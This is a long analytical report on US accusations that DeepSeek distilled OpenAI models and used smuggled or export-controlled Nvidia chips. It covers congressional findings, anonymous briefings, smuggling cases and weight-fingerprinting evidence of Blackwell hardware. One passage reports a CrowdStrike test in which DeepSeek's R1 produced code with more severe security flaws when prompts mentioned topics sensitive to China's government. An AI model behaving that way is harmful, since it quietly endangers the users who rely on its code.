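The finding is well supported. Anyone can check it by asking the chatbot about Taiwan, and Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". *Wired* had explained in January 2025 that the censorship came from both a filter on top of the model and bias built in during training.

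### The wording of the distillation finding

Only the distillation finding came with substantial new evidence. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning and had used its models to grade answers. The committee added that DeepSeek's staff had bought "dozens of accounts" under aliases and paid for them through international banking channels. It gave no source, dates or payment records for this claim.

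The committee and its members expressed very different degrees of certainty about the same evidence.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Report, section heading | "Potential Unauthorized Distillation" |
| Report, summary | "Highly likely" that DeepSeek used "unlawful" techniques |
| Report, section text | DeepSeek personnel "infiltrated U.S. AI models" |
| Democratic press release | DeepSeek "was likely trained" on unlawfully obtained material |
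| Republican press release | DeepSeek "was trained" on unlawfully obtained material |
| Moolenaar's letter of January 2026, citing the report | DeepSeek "steals intellectual property" |

The Democrats' wording fits the evidence better. OpenAI's records could not show what DeepSeek trained on, so "likely" was the most the committee could defend. The word "unlawful" is also doubtful, because the only rule the committee quoted in this section was a clause in OpenAI's terms of use. By January 2026, Moolenaar was citing the report as if it had proved theft.

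### The estimate of 60,000 chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted from export" to China. Its numbers come from the SemiAnalysis estimate of 31 January 2025, not from a count of its own. In that estimate, *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. They warned against reading this as 50,000 H100s, as some commentators had done. High-Flyer's older A100s bring the total to 60,000.

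| Chip | Estimated number | Could a Chinese company have bought it lawfully? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes; High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before the controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until 9 April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

If these figures are right, DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought 50,000 of the 60,000 chips lawfully. They could instead have bought some of the H800s illegally after the cut-off, but the estimate does not include their purchase dates. Only the 10,000 H100s necessarily imply that somebody broke US export law.

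The evidence for the H100s is also the weakest. The committee cited a technical paper from August 2024 that describes the cluster of 10,000 A100s, and DeepSeek has reported using 2,048 H800s. The committee cited only the SemiAnalysis estimate for the H100s. Patel and colleagues gave two other reasons to think the fleet was large. DeepSeek had boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips, and it did not mention in its paper on R1 how much computing power it had used. The A100s and lawfully bought H800s would be enough to explain the advertisements.

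The word "currently" made the fleet sound more suspicious than it was. Nvidia could still sell H20s to China without a licence when SemiAnalysis published its estimate. A Commerce Department spokesperson later told The National (2025) that these chips had "flowed freely into China" under the Biden administration. The committee could describe the same 30,000 chips as restricted on 16 April because the government had imposed a licence requirement a week earlier. The description was accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that DeepSeek had acquired tens of thousands of chips illegally.

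The press releases encouraged that reading. Under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement", both parties wrote that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared for trading, research, training and serving users, not how many they had used to develop a model. In the report, the committee criticised Nvidia for selling China the most advanced chips the rules allowed, then moved directly to "growing evidence" that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were importing banned ones. Most of the 60,000 chips were traded lawfully, but the total also made the suspected smuggling look larger.

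Other writers repeated the charge with fewer qualifications. FDD's *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025) restated the committee's claim as an allegation that DeepSeek had illicitly accessed Nvidia's chips to train its most advanced models. Huot-Marchand wrote that the report claimed DeepSeek was using H100s, although the committee had only repeated an outside estimate.

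US rules also restrict the use of American chips in Chinese supercomputers above certain thresholds, even chips that exporters may otherwise sell. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought that the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 likely breached this restriction. If the group was right, DeepSeek's disclosed H800s could be a legal problem as well as the alleged H100s. The committee did not make this argument in April.

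### Singapore as evidence of smuggling

The committee cited Nvidia's accounts to support its suspicion of smuggling. In January 2022, China accounted for 25% of Nvidia's sales and Singapore for less than 5%. After the controls took effect, Singapore's share overtook China's, yet chips physically shipped to Singapore made up less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The committee wrote that this "raises questions" about whether Chinese customers were diverting chips sold through Singapore.

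The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The Reuters headline in its endnote described only fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. A second Reuters headline that the committee cited, from a few days later, quoted a minister saying the servers in the case "may" contain such chips. The committee relied on a Tom's Hardware report for the connection to DeepSeek.

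The committee said the arrests came "immediately after" Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's January letter warning of smuggling through Singapore. They came about a month after it, and the committee gave no evidence that the letter had prompted them. The White House and the FBI were already looking into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. investigates whether DeepSeek smuggled Nvidia AI GPUs via Singapore*.

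### The letter to Nvidia

On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia with a deadline of 30 April. According to Claims Journal (2025), they asked for information on customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and on the companies that ultimately used those chips. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore. They also asked for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and any contracts with Chinese organisations under US restrictions. The lawmakers argued that DeepSeek's ability to build cutting-edge models suggested that "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist" (quoted by Mintz). This inference is weak because DeepSeek could also have built its models with lawfully purchased chips and better engineering.

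Nvidia responded publicly the same day, saying that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". It said that its Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that it shipped the products elsewhere, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". It added that if the government objected to a sale, "it would instruct us". Newsio's *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter’* (2025) has the fullest version of the statement.

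Nvidia's point about billing explains why Singapore's share of revenue differs from its share of shipments. Smuggling is still possible, since a buyer in Taiwan or Malaysia could resell chips after Nvidia had delivered them. Nvidia did not say whether it believed DeepSeek had H100s. Its shares fell almost 7% that day, but it had announced a $5.5 billion charge over the H20 the evening before, so it is hard to tell how much the committee's letter contributed to the fall.

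### Nvidia's records and the letter to the Commerce Department

Nvidia later gave the House Select Committee on China internal documents. They cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*. Moolenaar drew on them in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 28 January 2026, which the committee published, to allege that Nvidia's technical staff had helped DeepSeek reach near-frontier performance on H800 chips.

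Moolenaar's account shows that Nvidia and DeepSeek had a working relationship. Nvidia proposed packaging a DeepSeek model as a ready-made product for business customers to run on its chips. It also used R1 to write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Nvidia said it aimed to strengthen the wider AI market and improve its own products. A chip maker has an ordinary commercial reason to help developers use its hardware well.

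The passages that Moolenaar quoted don't show how much Nvidia's help contributed to V3, since they don't identify what its staff changed or how many GPU hours they saved. One gives the figure of 2.788 million GPU hours, which DeepSeek had itself published. The other credits the efficiency gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". DeepSeek used the same words in its technical report on V3 to describe its own engineering, so the Nvidia employee who wrote the passage may have been summarising that report. Moolenaar also wrote that Nvidia's support had dramatically improved R1, although the GPU-hour figure is for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.

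The quoted records also do not show that DeepSeek smuggled chips. Nvidia sold H800s lawfully in China until October 2023, and Moolenaar did not accuse it of breaking the law by supporting them afterwards. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had appeared to be a civilian laboratory at the time and was not on any US blacklist. He wrote that Nvidia had treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". His letter contains no findings from the customer information that he and Krishnamoorthi demanded in April 2025, so it adds no information about smuggling through Singapore or Malaysia.

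Moolenaar relied on other sources for the danger to national security. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had reported in October 2025 that Chinese military institutions, including hospitals and mobilisation offices, were deploying DeepSeek's models. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a military hospital could have downloaded them without help from DeepSeek or Nvidia. The House Select Committee on China announced that Nvidia products had been used by DeepSeek "and then procured" by the Chinese military, but the letter describes the military adopting DeepSeek's models, not buying Nvidia's chips.

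Moolenaar also cited a test by the security company CrowdStrike. When prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs or Falun Gong, R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. CrowdStrike could not determine why. Moolenaar asked Lutnick to propose restrictions on the use of Chinese models in American industries, and to clarify how exporters of H200s should keep the chips from military users. He wanted strict enforcement even if it prevented all H200 exports to China.

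Nvidia replied that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. It also accused the administration's critics of "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", according to 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be 'nonsensical'*. Neither remark addresses the claim that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek train its models.

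The committee later questioned Nvidia about a different matter. In November 2026 Moolenaar and two other committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about his dealings with Alice Huang, an executive at the company Megaspeed, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). The committee interviewed him on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day.

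### The recommendations and what followed

The committee made ten recommendations on export controls and Chinese AI, and several more on preparing for strategic surprise. The government had already acted on the H20 when the report appeared. By December 2026 it had adopted parts of some other proposals.

| Recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Extend controls to chips such as the H20 | Required a licence before the report appeared; approved limited H20 sales after August 2025 and opened H200 sales to case-by-case review in January 2026 |
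| Control remote access to US chips | Adopted in part: BIS introduced a licence requirement above a threshold in November 2026 |
| Scrutinise exports to high-risk countries and increase prosecutions | Adopted in part: the Justice Department brought several smuggling cases |
| Consider making chip makers track and report end users | A narrower step: exporters of H200s must certify that the chips will not serve military purposes |
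| Require chips to verify their location before export to high-risk countries | Not adopted in early 2026, when the Chip Security Act was pending in Congress |

A Commerce Department official told a House committee in February 2026 that the government was stepping up efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In June Senator Elizabeth Warren cited several recent Justice Department cases, including alleged diversion through Malaysia and Thailand, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Location verification had made less progress. Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* describes the Chip Security Act as a bill that could still disrupt Nvidia's plans for China. On 12 November Moolenaar urged Congress to include export-control legislation in the year-end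 defence bill, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026).

The committee also wanted more money for BIS, tighter controls on chip-making equipment in cooperation with Japan and the Netherlands, and rewards for whistleblowers. It proposed defining AI models by their dangerous capabilities as well as computing power, setting security standards to protect American models against distillation, and banning federal agencies from buying Chinese models. To avoid strategic surprise, it recommended that the national security agencies monitor Chinese AI progress, include AI in their planning exercises and prepare for crises.

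Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had already made some of these proposals in their letter of 29 January 2025, when they asked for controls on the H20, a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models and closer scrutiny of shipments through Singapore. The letter came early enough to have influenced the H20 decision, though there is no public evidence that it did. The committee published its report too late to influence that decision, since Nvidia had disclosed the licence requirement the day before, on 15 April.

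Moolenaar's committee later described these events in the reverse order. In July 2025, when he objected to the resumption of H20 sales, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) stated that the H20 ban had "closely followed" the report. It also said the report had found that H20s were instrumental in enabling R1. The April report counts H20s in DeepSeek's estimated fleet but presents no evidence that DeepSeek used them to train R1.

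## Smuggled Blackwell chips: the press report and the unnamed officials

The House committee made its accusations under its own name and listed its sources, but three later disclosures came from unnamed people: a State Department official in June 2025, six sources who spoke to the technology news site The Information in December, and a senior Trump administration official in February 2026. Over those eight months, the allegations expanded from H100s of uncertain origin to several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips in China.

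### The State Department official, June 2025

Reuters interviewed the State Department official in June 2025, and NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* carries the full text. The official's most serious claim was that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, beyond letting them download its models. The official also said DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. In April the committee had shown only that Chinese law could compel DeepSeek to share such data.

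The official supported the military claim with one figure, saying that procurement records of the People's Liberation Army and related defence bodies mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the figure. Even a correct count would not establish that the company had dealt with the military, because a military buyer can name DeepSeek's published models in an order without contacting the company. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to military research institutions. That would be direct help, but Reuters did not name any institution or contract in its report.

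The official said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia, and was trying to reach American chips remotely through data centres there. The official would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls, and gave no details of the shell companies. The accusation was weaker than it sounded, because "access" could include renting H100s abroad, which was generally lawful at the time, and "sought to" describes an attempt. The official did not explicitly claim that DeepSeek had brought any H100s into China.

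Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the US ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI start-up had claimed on television in January. Reuters could not establish the number. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". It did not explain how it had conducted the review, and its sales records would not necessarily show resellers' later sales. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The official had "nothing to announce at this time" about sanctions or further controls.

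### The Information's report, December 2025

Six people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to build its next big model. The site published their account on 10 December 2025. Unlike the State Department official, these sources said the smuggling had already happened and described how it was done.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describe the reported smuggling method. A shell company bought enough Nvidia servers to fill a data centre and installed them in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's partners, which build servers around its chips, sent inspectors to confirm that the installation complied with export rules. After the inspectors left, dealers took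 the servers apart, moved the parts through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in Chinese data centres. The smugglers preferred eight-chip servers to the 72-chip GB200 NVL72 rack because the smaller machines are easier to transport and maintain.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components*, the sources said DeepSeek had been buying Nvidia chips indirectly for two years. The earliest purchases must have been older chips, since Blackwell servers did not ship in quantity until around the end of 2024.

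The Information did not identify its sources. It also did not specify the countries, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Six sources are much stronger evidence than one if each learned of the scheme separately, but only slightly stronger if they all heard of it from the same smuggler or read the same intelligence summary. Readers cannot tell which was the case. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to OODA Loop's *China’s DeepSeek Uses Banned Nvidia Chips for AI Model*.

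DeepSeek had a motive. Tom's Hardware pointed to its paper on the V3.2 model, published eight days earlier, in which DeepSeek wrote that it planned to use more computing power for pre-training. The Decoder added that Blackwell chips have hardware suited to sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to cut running costs by activating only parts of a model at a time. But DeepSeek could have met the same need by renting Blackwell chips abroad, with far less legal risk to everyone involved. It might have preferred its own cluster in China for secrecy, or because a foreign operator could cut off its access, but that is a guess.

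### Nvidia's denial and its location software

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of phantom data centres built to deceive it and its partners, then dismantled and rebuilt elsewhere. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," it added. Gizmodo remarked on how specific this denial was. Nvidia did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, or that someone had smuggled them in a simpler way.

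Fortune reported that when Anthropic wrote earlier that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Nvidia's tone had changed by 3 December 2026, when Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang acknowledged the smuggling but did not say that DeepSeek had benefited from it. How much the government had told Nvidia also remained in dispute. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, describes a Republican senator's demand for Commerce Department letters that would show what warnings the company had received.

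On the day The Information published its report, Nvidia confirmed it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Reuters had revealed the project a day earlier. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the software measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

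Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, while one just across the strait in Malaysia could answer in a few. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The method also requires proof that the right chip is answering, so Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell chips, which have stronger features for attestation, the process by which a chip proves its identity cryptographically.

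The software's weakness is that customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers would have no reason to. It could still help if a data centre had run it from the start, because it would be suspicious if hundreds of chips stopped reporting soon after an inspection. The Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require chip makers to include location verification before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

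Nvidia also had to consider its Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator had summoned the company in July 2025 over fears that somebody could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia therefore stressed that its software could only read data from a chip and that there was "no kill switch". A year later, Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence, apparently the same project, to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

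### The reported route and later cases

The alleged quantity was plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If "several thousand" means 5,000, and a Blackwell B200 counts as a little over two H100s, the chips DeepSeek allegedly obtained would make up less than 2% of the central estimate.

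Smugglers diverting a large order would have had to plan for an inspection. Epoch AI cites earlier reporting on a broker called William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was installed properly.

The closest parallel is a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others of routing $2.5 billion in servers through a front company in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). In November, Bloomberg used loan filings to find a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

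| Step in the route The Information described | What the later cases add |
|---|---|
| A front company in Southeast Asia buys the servers | Prosecutors allege the same in the Super Micro case |
| Inspectors see the real servers, which dealers then dismantle | Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone and that inspectors saw non-working dummies |
| Dealers ship the servers in pieces | Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes |
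| Smugglers prefer eight-chip servers | A 72-chip rack also reached Shanghai |
| The chips reach DeepSeek | Epoch AI's April 2026 tables of smuggling cases have no entry for DeepSeek |

The detail about dummy servers makes Nvidia's scepticism look particularly weak. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), two men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto dummy servers before a Commerce Department check in December 2025. Nvidia called the staging of data centres far-fetched that same month. CFO Dive quotes the indictment as referring to "thousands" of such dummies.

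Some details of The Information's account still lack support. Tom's Hardware wrote that smugglers carried the servers in suitcases, but a complete eight-chip Blackwell server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so this could be true only of parts. Five thousand chips would fill 625 servers, and dismantling and rebuilding that many is slow. The Super Micro defendants allegedly found it easier to ship servers in boxes.

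Public trade data would probably not settle the matter, because a large smuggling operation can evidently leave little trace in it. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) searched trade records for Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, and found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply a price of around $31,000 per chip. At that price, DeepSeek's alleged chips would have cost more than ten times the total value of those shipments.

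The later cases show that smugglers could do roughly what The Information described, and that some probably did so on a larger scale, but none of the cases connects any of the chips to DeepSeek.

### The official's claim of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and expected the company to remove "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips. The official also thought the model had probably learned from models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official declined to say how the government knew any of this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined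 to comment, DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, and the Chinese embassy objected in general terms to US export controls.

The location is legally the most important part of the claim, because renting the same chips abroad would ordinarily have been lawful. The official qualified that part with "likely".

Reuters described the statement as the US government's "confirmation" that DeepSeek had the chips. It was confirmation in the sense that a government official now endorsed the claim. It would be independent evidence only if the government had learned of the chips from somewhere other than The Information's sources, and the official would not discuss how it learned of them. The official also did not confirm the route through dismantled data centres. The remarks about distillation are even harder to treat as separate evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both made the same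 accusation that month.

Reuters wrote that the model could appear as soon as the following week, but DeepSeek did not release V4 until April. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, so the later release is weak evidence against the claim about the chips.

The prediction about technical indicators makes the claim harder to refute. Suppose that training on Blackwell chips leaves detectable traces in a published model 80% of the time if the developer doesn't try to remove them. Finding no traces would then be fairly strong evidence against the official's claim, because that result would be five times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. But if there is a 90% chance that DeepSeek removes every trace, a model trained on Blackwell chips would show no traces 92% of the time, and finding none would provide almost no evidence against the claim.

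The official also made the claim harder to deny by telling Reuters that DeepSeek planned to say publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei chips. Reuters reported this two days later in *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026). Anyone who accepted the official's prediction would treat such a statement as part of the cover-up. To clear itself, DeepSeek would have had to open its training records or its data centre to outsiders, which few companies would do in response to an unnamed accuser.

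The official may still have been right. A company with smuggled chips would have good reason to hide them, and the official may have known of plans to do so. Any traces that DeepSeek failed to remove would also support the claim. In November 2026, an outside researcher reported such traces in V4 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. But in February, readers had only the official's word, and the official had already explained away the most obvious evidence that could have counted against the claim.

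### Why February

The official may have wanted to warn DeepSeek. The statement came shortly before an expected release, and by naming the region and predicting a cover-up, the official let DeepSeek know that Washington was watching its data centre. But the statement was badly designed as a warning, because the official threatened no penalty, and telling DeepSeek that investigators would look for technical indicators gave it another reason to remove them.

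There is more evidence for an argument inside Washington. On 8 December, two days before The Information's report, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. By late February the shipments were still held up over the conditions attached to them, and the administration had not yet decided whether DeepSeek could buy H200s. Moolenaar had already used the smuggling claim to argue against the H200 decision in a 12 December letter to the Commerce Secretary, which said DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips". The letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), cites only Bloomberg's summary of The Information's report.

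Reuters' February story gave opponents of H200 sales the same opportunity. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that companies "brazenly violating" export controls would not respect conditions barring military use. Saif Khan, another former official, said that reliance on smuggled chips showed how short of chips China was, and that H200 approvals would be "a lifeline". Both had served under President Biden, though, and neither was the source. The source declined to discuss what the news meant for H200 sales, and said only that US policy was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". An official who supported H200 sales could have said the same to show that the administration still firmly opposed selling China the newest chips.

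The Blackwell story may also have come from ordinary reporting. Reuters had been covering DeepSeek's chips since early 2025, and after The Information's report, the obvious question was whether the government agreed with it. Two days after the Blackwell story, Reuters cited two other sources as saying that DeepSeek had given early access to V4 to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD, so its reporters were evidently working on the launch anyway. This explains well why Reuters asked in February, but not why an official answered.

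The dispute over H200 sales is the most likely reason the official spoke, but the evidence is circumstantial and does not show which side the official was on.

### What an anonymous briefing can achieve

An anonymous briefing lets a government use secret information without revealing where it came from. If the government knew about Inner Mongolia from an informant or an intercepted message, a published document could have exposed the source. An anonymous briefing also commits the government to little, because the administration could disown an unnamed official's remark or never repeat it. A finding, attributed to a named source, that DeepSeek had smuggled chips would give Congress reason to ask why the company had not been punished, and Beijing reason to retaliate. The February official was even harder to hold to account than the June one, because Reuters identified the June official's department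 but placed the February official only in the "Trump administration".

Some people in the supply chain could act on these reports without proof. A server maker that read The Information's account might reinspect a data centre, and a dealer might ask for more money to take the risk. It is not publicly known whether the reports led anyone to do so.

Allied governments and courts need more than the public claims. A Malaysian customs officer cannot search for an unnamed shell company, and a prosecutor cannot put an unnamed official's belief before a jury. American officials may have given allies names and serial numbers in private, but an ally that wants to act openly has to justify itself to its own courts and companies, and the public claims contained nothing it could cite. DeepSeek, for its part, could hardly disprove a purchase with no date, seller or exact quantity.

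Anonymous claims can also gain authority through repetition, without new evidence. Moolenaar repeated the claims of six unnamed people as fact within two days of the report that cited them. A January 2026 story carried by LexisNexis presented what one State Department official had told Reuters as something that "U.S. officials believe".

The Shanghai rack was easier to trace because its serial number appeared in loan documents. Bloomberg looked the number up in a public warranty database, which listed the Taiwanese company Gigabyte as the manufacturer. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Three days after Bloomberg's story, it said the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). That gave investigators a specific shipment to trace, although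 nobody had yet confirmed how the rack reached China.

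## Traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's published models

On 12 November 2026, almost nine months after the unnamed official spoke to Reuters, Will DePue published the first technical evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips. DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit group Unemployment Labs, analysed the weights of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. He found a numerical pattern typical of Blackwell chips in both versions of V4, the larger V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. V3 has the pattern of the older Hopper generation. DePue also found Blackwell patterns in four models from three other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

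### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training begins, developers set a model's weights to random numbers, because weights that all started out equal would receive the same corrections and learn the same thing. A formula computes these pseudo-random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Owen explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (2026) that PyTorch, the software in which most developers build their models, uses a formula called Philox.

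An AI chip fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the work among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread has its own list of numbers, and the threads take turns filling positions. Suppose thread A's list begins a1, a2, thread B's begins b1, b2, and so on. Three threads would fill a row of weights as a1, b1, c1, a2, b2, c2. Four threads would fill it as a1, b1, c1, d1, a2, b2. The lists are the same in both cases, but the rows differ from the fourth position onwards.

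The number of threads depends on the chip's number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. When a block of weights is large enough to occupy the whole chip, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core.

| Chip | Cores | Threads | DeepSeek model with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 SXM, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
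| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

If a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip each filled a block of 100 million weights this way from the same seed, only the first 270,336 weights would match, less than 0.3% of the block.

Training then changes most of the weights, but those for vocabulary entries reserved for words that never occur in the training text keep their starting values almost exactly. The other weights still faintly resemble their starting values, because a trained weight is roughly its starting value, perhaps shrunk, plus all the corrections made during training. The corrections have little to do with the seed, so they largely cancel out when an analyst compares millions of weights with their supposed starting values.

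The academic paper *SeedPrints* (2025) found that a model's random starting values bias its choice of words in ways that stay measurable throughout training. Its experiments used models built like Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen, and it doesn't attempt to identify chips.

DePue knew neither the seeds nor the thread counts, so he searched for them. For each combination of seed and thread count he tried, he generated the starting weights it would have produced and compared them with the published model. The right seed with the wrong thread count produces the right numbers in the wrong places, so a good match identifies both. He then tested the best combination, without adjusting it, on weights he had kept out of the search.

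The search covered about 6 trillion combinations. PyTorch accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion of them, so DePue tried less than a millionth of the possible seeds. The search could succeed only if the developer had picked a seed in the range it covered. Engineers often do, because short numbers are easy to remember.

### Luck and error

Unemployment Labs measures the strength of a match in sigma, the typical size of a random fluctuation. Tossing a fair coin 10,000 times gives 5,000 heads on average, with a sigma of 50. A result of 5,400 heads would be 8 sigma above average, and 7,450 would be 49 sigma above.

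DePue had to allow for the size of his search, since some combinations will fit well by luck if enough are tried. He estimated that the best chance match among 6 trillion would reach about 8 sigma. This is slightly cautious, because a normal distribution gives an expected figure closer to 7.3. His strongest evidence for each of the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reported reached 20 sigma.

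A high sigma is possible even when little of the original weights survives. A perfect correlation over 10,000 weights comes to about 100 sigma, and so does a correlation of only 0.01 over 100 million weights. These figures rule out luck, but the method could still be mistaken, for instance if some other hardware or software arranged the numbers in the same way.

Among other checks against such mistakes, DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and the result matched the developer's statement every time. The most relevant to V4-Pro is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia says in its technical report that it used the GB200 for one phase of training, and DePue's method finds 152 cores, the same number as for V4-Pro. This record is good but leaves some room for error, because a method that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance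 of getting all 24 right.

The results for other developers are also evidence against the possibility that a newer version of PyTorch, rather than Blackwell chips, changed the arrangement of the numbers. If it had, recent models from every company that adopted that version should look like Blackwell models. But MiniMax-M2.7, released in the same month as V4, matches Hopper, as do the newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. Ant Group's models changed from Hopper to Blackwell between August and October 2026.

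The best check used real chips. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article on a Russian security news site, that DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and tried to recreate 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's starting weights. He recreated 461 with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those were bit-for-bit identical. He could not recreate them on an H100. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, he reproduced all 13 surviving rows on a GB200. The article mentions no such test for V4-Pro, so the case for that model rests on the search and the held-out weights.

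DePue found one alternative to Nvidia's chips: the MI300X, made by its competitor AMD, produces the same arrangement when set to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units. AMD's chips carry out one of the calculations slightly differently from Nvidia's. According to Owen, DePue found 377 values in V4-Flash where the two results should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which rules out AMD for that model.

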